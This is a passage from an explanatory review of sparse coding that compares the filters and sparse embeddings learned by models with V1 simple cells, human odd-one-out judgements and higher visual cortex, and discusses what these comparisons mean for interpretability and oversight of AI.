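By the mid-1990s, several researchers had trained learning algorithms on natural images to get such filters, but none had produced a complete set with all three properties. One obvious candidate was principal components, the directions along which the images vary most. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), showed that these components spread over the whole image patch and that most don't resemble the receptive field of any known cell. Randomly shifting the striped patterns that make up the images keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail but destroys the edges, and the components still look the same. Principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, and an edge is a relation among many pixels.

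Olshausen and Field used the sparse coding objective instead, with a penalty of $\log(1+a^2)$ on each coefficient $a$. Their procedure had four parts.

1. They took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels, and filtered them. Coarse patterns account for most of the variation in photographs, so squared error would mostly reward reproducing those. The filter evened out the coarse and fine patterns, a step called whitening, and removed the very finest detail, where the square pixel grid causes artefacts.
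2. They cut the photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and started with 192 random filters.
3. For each patch, they held the filters fixed and searched for the coefficients that gave the lowest total cost.
4. After every 100 patches, they held the coefficients fixed and adjusted the filters slightly.

The last step follows the rule

$$\Delta\phi_i = \eta\,\langle a_i\,(I-\hat{I})\rangle$$

where $\phi_i$ is now a filter, $I$ is the patch, $\hat{I}$ is its reconstruction and $\eta$ is a small step size. The angle brackets mean an average over patches. Each filter moves towards whatever the reconstruction left out, in proportion to how active the filter was. The procedure also kept adjusting the lengths of the filters so that all the coefficients varied by the same amount, which stops the code from evading the penalty.

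The filters settled after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all were localized, oriented and bandpass, and together they covered the full range of positions, orientations and scales. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Two other penalties, one of them L1, gave similar results. When Olshausen and Field made artificial images from a few sparse components, the same algorithm recovered those components, even ones that overlapped.

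They concluded that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. This does not establish whether other objectives would also produce such filters, or whether V1 optimizes for these two.

### Comparing the filters with real cells

The 1996 filters matched simple cells only approximately. The average filter was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. It responded to a frequency range of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 octaves for simple cells.

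Ringach (2002) made a more careful comparison in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*. He showed anaesthetised macaques rapid sequences of striped patterns and worked out which patterns drove each cell. After discarding recordings in which the eyes might have moved, he had 70 simple cells, and Gabor functions described most of their receptive fields well.

To compare shapes regardless of size or position, Ringach multiplied each receptive field's width by its frequency, giving $n_x = \sigma_x f$. Suppose a field has a bright stripe at its centre. When $n_x$ is 0.5, the dark stripes on either side are about 61% as strong as the centre, and the next bright ones are about 14% as strong. When $n_x$ is 0.1, the pattern fades to almost nothing before the first dark stripe, leaving only a blob.

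The macaque cells ranged from blobs to fields with several stripes. Most of the filters from sparse coding and from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for the least Gaussian directions in data, had more stripes than the real cells. Neither method produced many blobs, although blobs are common in macaque V1. The averages from 1996 were an earlier sign of this mismatch, because a Gabor function with a range of 1.1 octaves has an $n_x$ of about 0.52, and one with 1.5 octaves has about 0.39. Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories, because their predictions depend on the choice of images, the filtering and the algorithm.

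Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the problem to the kind of sparsity. Earlier models used a soft form, which limits average activity, much as an L1 penalty does. Rehn and Sommer limited the number of active neurons instead, which is an L0 constraint. Their network accurately predicted the distribution of receptive field shapes in both cats and monkeys, so the evidence from V1 seems to favour a hard limit. However, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) reported in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* that limiting average activity can produce the same variety of shapes if the model has about four times as many units as the image has pixels.

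All these models had another problem as accounts of the brain. The update rule above changes each connection according to the error of the whole reconstruction, but that error isn't available at a single synapse. Zylberberg and colleagues built a network of spiking neurons in which every change depends only on information that is available locally.

- A connection from a pixel to a neuron changes according to the activity at its two ends and its present strength.
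- Inhibition between two neurons grows when they tend to fire together.
- A neuron raises its threshold when it fires more often than a fixed target rate, and lowers it when it fires less often.

The target rate is low, so this network enforces sparsity too. It used 1,536 neurons to represent patches of 256 pixels, with about 75 spikes for an average patch. Its receptive fields included blobs, Gabor-like fields and long edge detectors, and covered the whole range of shapes in a set of macaque recordings. This shows that a brain could learn such a code. However, covering the range of shapes is a weaker result than matching how common each shape is, and the comparison included only the 116 of 250 macaque fields that the team could fit with a Gabor function.

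Other changes to the models also produce blobs. In a real scene, a near object hides a far one, but standard sparse coding adds overlapping features together. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, compared two sparse models that differed only in how they combined features. One added them, and the other kept the strongest feature at each pixel, which approximates one object hiding another. The second model produced a much higher proportion of blobs, close to the proportion in macaques. Changing the image filtering altered the features' shapes in both models.

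A hard limit on activity, a larger dictionary and a better model of occlusion can therefore all bring the shapes closer to those of real cells. We can't tell from the shapes alone which of these, if any, the brain relies on.

### Changing what animals see

Comparing learned filters with mature cells can't show how the cells' receptive fields developed. Many receptive fields have some structure before an animal opens its eyes, but early visual experience also changes them. Neuroscientists have reared cats under unusual visual conditions to find out how. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, gave models similarly altered images from two simulated eyes and compared the results with those of the experiments.

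The three learning methods were ICA, k-means and a product of experts. K-means sorts patches into clusters and assigns each patch to a single cluster. The product of experts fits a long-tailed probability distribution to the output of each filter. The table compares the product-of-experts model with cats. After normal input, 17% of the model's units were monocular, meaning they responded to only one eye, or almost only one.

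| Rearing condition | Cats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes see stripes in one direction | More cells prefer that direction | More units prefer that direction |
| Each eye sees a different direction | Fewer binocular cells, and each eye's cells prefer the direction it saw | Same pattern but weaker, with 31% monocular |
| One eye covered | In one study, 1 of 84 cells responded to the covered eye | No unit responds more to the covered eye |
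| Eyes covered in turn | In one study, 91% monocular | 89% monocular |
| One eye covered, with some normal vision | Both eyes recover, but few cells are binocular | 10% normal input restores many responses to the covered eye |
| Eyes point in different directions | About 80% monocular, with no strongly binocular cells | 2% strongly binocular |

All three methods reproduced the main changes, although recovery after covering one eye was much weaker with ICA. This is the closest the theory has come to an experimental test. Impressively, models designed for normal vision also predict the effects of abnormal vision.

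The match is looser than the table suggests. One study of striped rearing found about 60% more cortex devoted to the experienced direction, while others found three to six times as much. The size of the effect in the model depends on how strongly the researchers filter the images. In both striped conditions, 10% of the training images were normal, because without them the models mostly lost their preference for particular directions. Hunt and colleagues suggest that this 10% may stand in for structure present before the eyes open.

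A larger difficulty is that these experiments changed the input but not the learning process. They show that V1 adapts to the statistics of its input, as a sparse code does. Any other learning rule that adapts in the same way would pass the same test, including ICA, which has no term that penalises activity.

Hunt and colleagues also proposed a new experiment, in which animals grow up seeing mostly visual noise where each pixel varies independently, with most values near average and a few extreme. Even when half the images were natural, their models developed receptive fields covering only a few pixels, mostly with no preferred direction. Ordinary Gaussian noise had a much weaker effect. If animals developed the same small fields, we would know that V1 is sensitive to sparse structure in its input, but not that V1 limits its own activity.

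### How sparse activity in V1 is

Researchers can also check directly whether V1 activity is sparse, using two measures. Population sparseness describes how few neurons respond to one image, and lifetime sparseness describes how few images make one neuron respond.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, used a microscope to record 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while the animals viewed 2,250 natural images. On average, only about six neurons in the first animal and four in the second, or around 0.5% of those recorded, responded to any one image at more than half of their own maximum.

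This percentage depends partly on how many images the neuron is shown. Suppose a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, with many weak responses and a few strong ones. Its largest response to $N$ images will typically be about $\ln N$ times its average response, so the share of images above half that maximum is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is 10% for 100 images but about 2% for 2,250, so the same neuron would look sparser if it were shown more images. Still, the neurons Tang and colleagues recorded were sparser than an exponential distribution would imply.

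Tang and colleagues also tested whether the weaker responses matter. A decoder using all the responses was 54% accurate at identifying which of the 2,250 images the first monkey was viewing. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, its accuracy was 28%, and it needed the strongest 40% to reach 99% of its full performance. So a few neurons carry a disproportionate share of the information, but the rest is spread over many weaker responses that a strict sparse code would set to zero.

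A more recent study, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026), found much less sparseness. The team recorded 453 V1 neurons in two macaques and trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses. The predictions were accurate for 443 neurons, and the team used the network to estimate those neurons' responses to 1.2 million images. They called a neuron sparse if its distribution of responses was at least as lopsided as an exponential one. By that standard, about 70% of the V1 neurons were not sparse, although the neurons formed a continuum with no natural dividing line.

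Many of these neurons fired at a moderate rate even when the monkey saw a plain grey screen. One visual feature raised that rate and a different one lowered it. Standard sparse coding allows negative coefficients, but a negative coefficient only reverses light and dark in the same filter. The suppressing features that Karantzas and colleagues found often differed in direction, fineness or texture as well. A person who looked only at the images that excite such a neuron most would miss the features that suppress it. The same problem arises with the language-model neurons whose positive and negative activations represent different things.

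The two studies aren't directly comparable. Tang and colleagues recorded from one layer near the surface of the cortex and counted strong responses, while Karantzas and colleagues sampled neurons at different depths and looked at the whole range of responses. V1 may well be very sparse in some layers and much less so in others.

Some recordings show high-dimensional activity, which can seem like evidence against sparse coding. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues released data on mice viewing 2,800 natural images (*Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex*, 2018). *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports that the variance of the $n$-th principal component of such activity falls off as $1/n$. If this held exactly for 2,800 components, the first ten would carry about a third of the variance and the first hundred about 60%, with the rest spread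 over the other 2,700.

But high-dimensional activity can be sparse. If each image activated a single neuron of its own, the code would be as sparse as possible, and its activity would have about as many dimensions as there are images. These variances also stay the same when you rotate the axes, whereas sparsity does not, so the $1/n$ result describes the geometry of the activity and is little evidence about individual neurons. It is evidence against the idea that V1 removes all correlations between neurons, because that would spread the variance much more evenly. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) analysed even larger recordings, of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in each of five mice. It found that information about tiny differences in the direction of stripes kept increasing as the analysis included more neurons. That fits the finding that weak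 responses matter, but the stimuli were simple stripes, not natural images.

Development seems to present another problem. A learner that minimises activity should become sparser as it learns, but Pietro Berkes and colleagues found that V1 activity in young ferrets watching natural films became less sparse as the animals grew. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied that a sparse coding model can change in either direction, depending on its starting point. In two runs of the spiking network, sparseness fell during training when the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and rose when it started with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both runs ended with similar receptive fields and similar sparseness. Olshausen and Field's original program could also become more or less sparse, depending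 on the initial size of its filters.

Given this reply, the ferret data no longer rule out sparse coding. The reply also means that the theory doesn't predict whether sparseness will rise or fall unless someone measures the starting state of the cortex, so a trend in either direction is weak evidence.

Even clear evidence of sparse activity wouldn't show that V1 learns by sparse coding. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) make this distinction in their review, *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*. Because spikes use energy, for example, a brain might keep most neurons quiet regardless of how it learns.

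### Other ways to get edge filters

If only sparse coding produced edge filters, finding them in V1 would be strong evidence for it. In fact, many learning rules produce them. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explain why. Hebbian learning strengthens a connection when both ends are active together, and they consider the general rule

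$$\Delta w \propto x\,f(w^\top x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ is the neuron's set of weights and $f$ is some nonlinear function. Sparse coding with one neuron is a special case, in which $f$ works like a threshold and the weights have a fixed overall length. ICA and several models of synapses are also special cases.

For example, when $f(u) = u^3$, the rule favours filters whose outputs have a large average fourth power. An edge filter gives an output near zero on most patches of a photograph and a large output on a few, while a random filter's output is closer to a bell curve. At a variance of 1, the average fourth power is 3 for a bell curve and 6 for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, as the edge filter's output does. The rule therefore moves a filter towards detecting edges. When $f(u) = u$, only the variance matters, and whitening makes the variance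 equal for all filters of the same length, so the rule doesn't favour any of them.

Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on whitened photographs. Seven produced localized, oriented filters, and reversing the sign of those seven produced random-looking patterns. The other three, which were linear or symmetric, failed as expected. They conclude that localized receptive fields don't require sparse activity across the network or more units than inputs. The images and the way researchers filter them largely determine the result.

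Nothing in a rule of this kind makes neurons learn different filters, so a population also needs some way for neurons to influence one another. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, trained 256 model neurons with a Hebbian rule. When the neurons learned independently, many developed nearly identical receptive fields. When the researchers divided each neuron's response by a measure of the whole population's activity, as V1 appears to do, the neurons developed a wide range of preferred directions. The resulting code was sparse, although the rule includes no reconstruction error term or explicit sparsity penalty.

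Other training goals give related results. Bricken's noise-trained networks developed edge detectors, and the first layers of image classifiers, which are trained to predict correct labels, typically contain edge filters too. Karantzas and colleagues based their V1 predictors on the first layer of such a classifier, and the predictions for 98% of the neurons passed their accuracy test. They had adjusted that layer to fit the recordings, so this result doesn't show that classification alone reproduces V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that networks more robust to disturbances match macaque V1 better. Robustness may therefore explain some properties of V1 that researchers have attributed to sparsity.

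Nonlinear Hebbian rules find edges because edges are sparse in photographs. This supports the optimists' premise that the factors behind natural data are sparse, but it undermines the further claim that a learner must limit its own activity to find those factors. The evidence from V1 therefore supports the third position in the dispute, at least for edges.

The best evidence that V1 does something specific to sparse coding comes from how its cells interact. Patterns outside a simple cell's receptive field can change its response, even though they don't drive the cell by themselves. A fixed linear filter can't do this, because anything outside the filter has no effect on the sum. In a sparse code, units compete to account for the input, so a unit can fall silent when another accounts for the same part better, as direction $a$ did in the first section once $c$ was available. *Visual Nonclassical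 Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) showed that one sparse coding model reproduces many of these effects. This is a harder test than producing edge filters, and basic ICA would fail it. But dividing each cell's response by the population's activity also lets neighbours suppress a cell, so it remains a rival explanation.

### From edges to concepts

The match with V1 is also limited, because researchers compare the range of filter shapes in a model with the range in an animal, without pairing each model unit with a particular cell. Edges vary continuously in direction, position and scale, with no natural boundary between edges at 40 degrees and edges at 45. Each system covers this range with a finite set of filters, and two systems can have the same kind of filter but divide the range differently. Sharing a kind of filter is a weaker match than an axis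 match, in which individual units respond to the same property.

The shared input could explain most of the agreement. Photographs contain edges similar to those an animal sees, and the rearing experiments show that receptive fields change when the animal's views change. A language model and a person have much less input in common. They may still share concepts, since people wrote the text the model learns from, but agreement between two systems that both learn from natural scenes isn't good evidence that they do.

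An edge filter also isn't a concept in the sense that matters for oversight. A simple cell responds to a contrast between light and dark at one place in the view, whether it comes from a table, a shadow or a printed letter. A person knows that a table still has an edge in a dark room, and that a shadow's border isn't the edge of an object. So even a person's use of the concept "edge" would differ from a simple cell's responses in many cases. Cats and ferrets have these cells too, so having them doesn't require human concepts.

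Olshausen and Field recognised a similar limit in 1996, when they left open whether the statistics of natural images could also explain the highly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages of vision.

Abstract concepts are also prone to absorption, a problem that edges mostly avoid. Edge filters at different positions and orientations don't imply one another the way "Labrador" implies "dog", so a sparse code can represent edges well without any pressure toward absorption. Most concepts that people have words for belong to hierarchies like that one, and the success in V1 gives little reason to expect sparse codes to preserve them.

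## Whether sparse codes line up with human judgements and higher brain areas

Concepts such as "animal", "food" or "tool" matter more for oversight than edges do, and the brain areas that respond to whole objects and scenes lie well beyond V1. Researchers look for a match at this level by giving people and machines the same judgements to make and comparing the dimensions behind their answers. They also use models' activity to predict recordings from higher visual areas.

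### The odd-one-out task

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, showed participants photographs of three objects, without captions, and asked them to pick the one least like the other two. They point out that the choice depends on context. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but with lipstick if the third object is a rock, since both are red. They collected about 1.45 million choices across 1,854 kinds of object and used a sparse code to work out which properties people relied on.

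The method gives each object $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, one per dimension, and measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product $S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$. The probability that people pair objects $i$ and $j$ and reject $k$ is then

$$P = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Fitting means finding the numbers that make the recorded choices most probable. An L1 penalty keeps many of these numbers at or near zero, and none can be negative, so each can represent how much of a property an object has. The resulting table is called an embedding.

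For example, suppose the only dimensions are "food" and "red", with a tomato at (2, 1), milk at (2, 0) and lipstick at (0, 2). The similarity is 4 for tomato and milk, 2 for tomato and lipstick, and 0 for milk and lipstick. The formula predicts that about 87% of people will reject the lipstick and 12% the milk. If a rock at (0, 0) replaces the milk, it predicts that 79% will pair the tomato with the lipstick.

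Rotating all the objects together leaves every dot product, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. People's choices therefore determine the geometry but not the axes, which come from the penalty and the ban on negative numbers. In the example, turning the axes by 45 degrees raises the total L1 from 7 to about 8.5 and makes two of the numbers negative. An embedding can predict choices very well even if people don't use its dimensions, so the dimensions need to be tested separately.

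Zheng and colleagues' embedding had 49 dimensions, and the median object had a nonzero value on 14 of them. The embedding predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. Guessing would get 33%, and no model could do better than about 67.3%, because people disagree with one another. When the team repeated the fit from different random starting points, about 39 dimensions on average correlated at 0.8 or more between any two runs.

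The group's later study, which used a similar number of choices, also tested the dimensions. Riesenhuber (2020) explains in *How the mind sees the world* that people could easily label most of them, and that labels such as "food-related" or "red" were consistent across people. Keeping only six to eleven dimensions per object preserved 95–99% of the model's performance. In a more demanding test, participants saw example images from the two ends of a dimension, with no label, and rated other objects along it. Their ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of objects, so they evidently understood the dimensions well enough to apply them.

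This is good evidence that a sparse code can describe human judgements in terms people understand, but weaker evidence that the mind itself uses one. Zheng and colleagues chose the penalty strength based on how well the embedding predicted held-out choices, but they tried only values between 0.007 and 0.010. They didn't try zero, so we can't tell whether a dense code would have predicted the choices equally well.

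### Fitting the same code to an image classifier

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used the same procedure to fit one sparse, non-negative embedding to people's odd-one-out choices and another to choices derived from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The human data were 4.7 million choices about the 1,854 objects. For VGG-16, the team recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer in response to 24,102 photographs of the same objects. In each of 20 million triplets, they took the two images with the largest dot product as the pair and the remaining image as the odd one out.

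The fits produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Both fits started with 150 dimensions and dropped unneeded ones by the same rule, so the similar totals aren't evidence of a match. The content of the dimensions is more informative. Two raters, who didn't know which system a dimension came from, classified each one as semantic (about what the object is or does), visual, mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in the network. A check that used word vectors instead of raters showed the same difference.

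The network's dimensions were also less interpretable. Dimensions the raters couldn't interpret accounted for 8.0% of the variance in the network's embedding and 3.8% in the human embedding. Mahner and colleagues conclude that making an embedding sparse and non-negative doesn't guarantee interpretable dimensions.

Many of the network's dimensions nevertheless looked familiar, and the team tested whether the labels given to them were right. They first learned a linear map from the network's activity to the dimensions to score new images. They then used heatmaps to show which part of an image drove a dimension, and an image generator to produce pictures that scored as high as possible on it. They also edited photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black or making bottles curvier. The results largely agreed with the labels.

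The mismatch appeared only when the team compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones. Animals consistently scored high on the human "animal" dimension. On the network's closest counterpart, some of those animals scored very low, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high, perhaps because photographs of animals often include such things. The network's "string" dimension included thin, curvy objects that weren't string-like. The earlier tests could easily miss this, because an image generated to score high on an "animal" dimension may well show an animal, but it doesn't show which animals the dimension misses. The label "sentiment neuron" had the same problem, but here human data show where the boundaries differ.

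Overall, the human and machine similarities correlated at 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the remaining pairs.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. People and the network often picked the same odd one out while relying on different dimensions. Someone who checked only whether a model's choices matched people's would therefore overestimate how similar the model's concepts are to human ones.

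### Newer vision and language models

Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in VGG-16 and four other networks, including CLIP. The bias was smaller in CLIP, perhaps because CLIP also learns from captions.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to a language model and a multimodal model, which can also take images as input. They collected 4.7 million judgements and derived 66 interpretable dimensions for each model. The embeddings aligned with activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical. According to *The Representational Alignment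 Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are now several generations old.

Text-only models seem to represent the appearance of objects less well than people do, whereas VGG-16 relies too much on it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, on the human choices. The model's accuracy fell short of the 67.7% ceiling set by disagreement between people, and it diverged from people on visual dimensions.

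A gap remains in more recent multimodal models. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to close it in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. For each triplet in their training data, they identified the human dimension that mattered most and had a language model write a short explanation based on it. They then trained the Qwen models to give that explanation followed by the human choice. Training improved all three sizes, which then predicted 56–57% of held-out human choices, still below the 64% that Zheng and colleagues' 49 dimensions predicted on their own test set.

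E and colleagues also report that the training made the models' internal activity more similar to people's brain activity. But before drawing their brain map, they set every decrease in similarity to nearly zero because they considered the decreases tiny and caused by noise, so the map shows only where similarity increased.

A model can also score high on similarity to humans when the match is only coarse. If it separates animals from vehicles but treats all animals alike, its similarities will still correlate with human ones. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a method that pairs human objects with model objects using only the distances between objects within each system. With CLIP models, it paired about 20% of the objects correctly, compared with roughly 0.05% by chance. With models trained only on unlabelled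 images, it did no better than chance on individual objects but better than chance on broad categories. How finely a model's geometry matches ours seems to depend heavily on what the model learns from, especially language.

### Why common similarity measures miss the axes

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), one of the most common ways to compare two systems, lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists. Because it uses only distances, RSA can't detect a rotation. Linear regression can't either, because it can learn to undo one.

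For example, RSA and regression both give a perfect score to the two systems in the earlier table of a mouse, an elephant, a marble and a truck, but the systems' single units match less well. The "animal" unit in system A has the values (1, 1, −1, −1), and it correlates at only 0.71 with its best match in system B, which has the values (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0). The other two units also correlate at 0.71.

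The clearest real example is a 2012 word-vector study by Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell, which Klindt and colleagues cite. Its sparse vectors scored twice as high as the dense ones for interpretability but did not predict behaviour or brain scans any better, so the two sets of vectors apparently differed mainly in their axes.

Murphy and colleagues' sparse vectors were also non-negative. Banning negative numbers restricts rotation too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sparsity.

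Zheng and colleagues later tested Murphy's sparse vectors on the odd-one-out task. The 2,500-dimensional version predicted 49.1% of human choices, and a set of 300-dimensional dense vectors predicted 49.3%. With 50 dimensions each, the sparse vectors scored 39.7% and the dense ones 48.6%. These comparisons are rough, since only 129 triplets consisted entirely of words in the sparse set, and the two kinds of vector differed in more than sparsity. But they give no sign that interpretable dimensions help a code predict human choices, and they suggest that sparse codes may need many more dimensions to do as well as dense ones.

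### Sparse components in the visual cortex

If brains have preferred axes, rotation-invariant measures may miss something important about them. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla developed an alternative called Sparse Component Alignment in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*. They used functional MRI (fMRI) scans of four people who had each viewed thousands of natural images. fMRI measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons.

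1. A factorisation explains the voxels' responses to all the images with 20 components. No value can be negative, and the method assumes in advance that large values are rare, which has much the same effect as an L1 penalty.
2. For each image, the researcher notes which component responds most strongly.
3. Two images count as similar if they have the same strongest component. The researcher averages the result over 50 runs of the factorisation.
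4. The same steps produce a similarity table for a neural network, and the score is the correlation between the two tables.

In simulations, rotating a system's axes further lowered the score, but RSA similarity between the rotated systems and the original stayed high.

The team looked at three pathways through the higher visual cortex. The ventral stream is involved in recognising objects, the lateral stream in perceiving motion and social interaction, and the dorsal stream in guiding action. Many components matched familiar concepts. In the ventral stream, one component's responses correlated at 0.80 with people's ratings of how prominent faces were in each image. Others responded to bodies (0.70), scenes (0.63), food (0.60) and text (0.44). The lateral stream had components for implied motion, hand actions and groups of people interacting.

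The table gives the scores for the image classifier AlexNet. The team found similar patterns in the newer networks it tested.

| Measure | Detects rotation | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction, untrained network | No | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Linear prediction, trained network | No | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA, trained network | No | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
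| Sparse Component Alignment, trained network | Yes | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

When fit is measured by linear prediction, a network trained to recognise objects matches the dorsal stream best, which is odd because object recognition is usually attributed to the ventral stream. Sparse Component Alignment gives a more plausible result, with a clear match only in the ventral stream. Marvi and colleagues conclude that the network's units and the ventral stream's neurons have similar axes.

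That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The most direct test of whether the axes match is to pair the components of brain and network one to one, and when the team did this, the similarity was only modest in all three streams. Two systems can group images similarly without having corresponding components. The networks' components also seemed to depend mostly on visual similarity, much as VGG-16's dimensions did. Each voxel averages over many neurons, so the results concern patches of cortex and may not hold for single cells.

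The team also compared the brain data with judgements from people who had arranged images by similarity. The sparse groupings and the full geometry gave much the same overall pattern, and both matched the judgements best in the ventral stream. As with the word vectors, the sparse description seems to keep the information that matters for behaviour but organise it differently.

### Sparse autoencoders and brain recordings

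Superposition could make two systems look less alike than they are. Suppose a unit in one system responds to a single feature, while the closest unit in another mixes that feature equally with two others. Even if both systems represent the same independent features, the two units correlate at only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that a one-to-one comparison would score 1 if a sparse method recovered the features perfectly.

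One test used tiny networks that stored 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Pairs of networks trained from different starting points mixed the features differently. With 16 or 32 neurons, the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) matched much better across a pair than the neurons did. With eight, the latents matched worse, probably because the two networks had represented different features.

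Longon and colleagues then predicted fMRI responses in the ventral stream from the activity of two image classifiers. Using SAE latents instead of the classifiers' neurons improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and by 3.5% for a vision transformer. These figures are for one participant, and they report very similar patterns in the other three. The autoencoders were trained without brain data.

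This improvement may not come from what the SAE learned. An SAE turns a network's activity into a larger set of signals and applies a nonlinear step, and either change could help a regression even if the SAE had learned nothing meaningful. Longon and colleagues therefore also use SAEs with random, untrained weights as a baseline. The 13.9% and 3.5% improvements are over raw neurons, but only an improvement over the untrained baseline would be evidence for the learned features. Regression can also combine many latents to predict one voxel, so better predictions don't mean that individual latents match individual voxels. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may be building new representations instead of separating features the network already had.

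*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) pairs SAE units from CLIP, DINOv2 and other vision models more directly with voxels by comparing their responses to the same images. It then uses the closest pairs to map the models' layers onto the cortex. There are so many units that some will resemble any given voxel by chance, so a pairing is convincing only if it holds up on images that weren't used to find it.

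Superposition can also distort geometric measures. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of neural network representations in superposition*, calculate the RSA score for two systems that represent the same $n$ features but pack them into $m$ neurons in unrelated random ways. With Gaussian weights, the expected score is about

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

For 1,000 features and 100 neurons, this is 0.09. RSA therefore makes the two systems look almost unrelated, even though they have identical features, which can be recovered from either system if the features are sparse enough. Liu and colleagues also show that two such systems can score lower than a pair that shares only some of its features but packs them less tightly.

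Two systems could share every feature and still differ in geometry, so a geometric match may not be the easiest kind to achieve, and a low RSA score doesn't prove that the systems' concepts differ. But the formula assumes that the two systems pack their features in unrelated ways, which may not be true of brains. Liu and colleagues note that some kinds of cell, such as those that respond to faces, are remarkably similar across individuals and even species. They consider it an open question whether the result applies to brain recordings.

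They found some support for the theory in two vision models, CLIP and DINO. For most of the layers they compared, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. But they had trained the SAEs on both models together, partly to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's latents, so some of the improvement must come from that objective.

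### Whether sparsity creates the match

The best way to find out whether sparsity matters is to leave it out, as Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did for 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. For each model, they computed the similarities between its representations of 22,248 object photographs, then described those similarities with 50 non-negative dimensions and no sparsity penalty. They also measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models.

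Online participants who tried to interpret a sample of the dimensions found no clear meaning in 78% of those that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Models with more recurring dimensions also better predicted human odd-one-out choices and activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. Within each model, the half of the dimensions that recurred more predicted 42% of human choices, and the other half predicted 37%. Chance is 33%, so even the more recurrent half captured only a small part of how people judge similarity.

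So readable dimensions that overlap with human judgements don't depend on a sparsity penalty. Requiring non-negative values may have some of the same effect. Suppose one object has only the first of two properties and another has only the second, so that they lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any small rotation then makes one of their coordinates negative, so the constraint fixes the axes without a penalty. This works only if some objects lack some properties altogether, which is a mild form of sparsity in the data, but the resulting code needn't be very sparse. In Marvi and colleagues' brain data, ordinary non-negative factorisation gave components whose measured sparsity was close to zero.

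The choice of images also favours a match. The 1,854 objects are all concrete things with common names, mostly photographed on their own. Almost any learner that can tell animals from food will produce some dimensions that people recognise. A test built from photographs of objects doesn't cover deception or being tested, the concepts an overseer would care about most.

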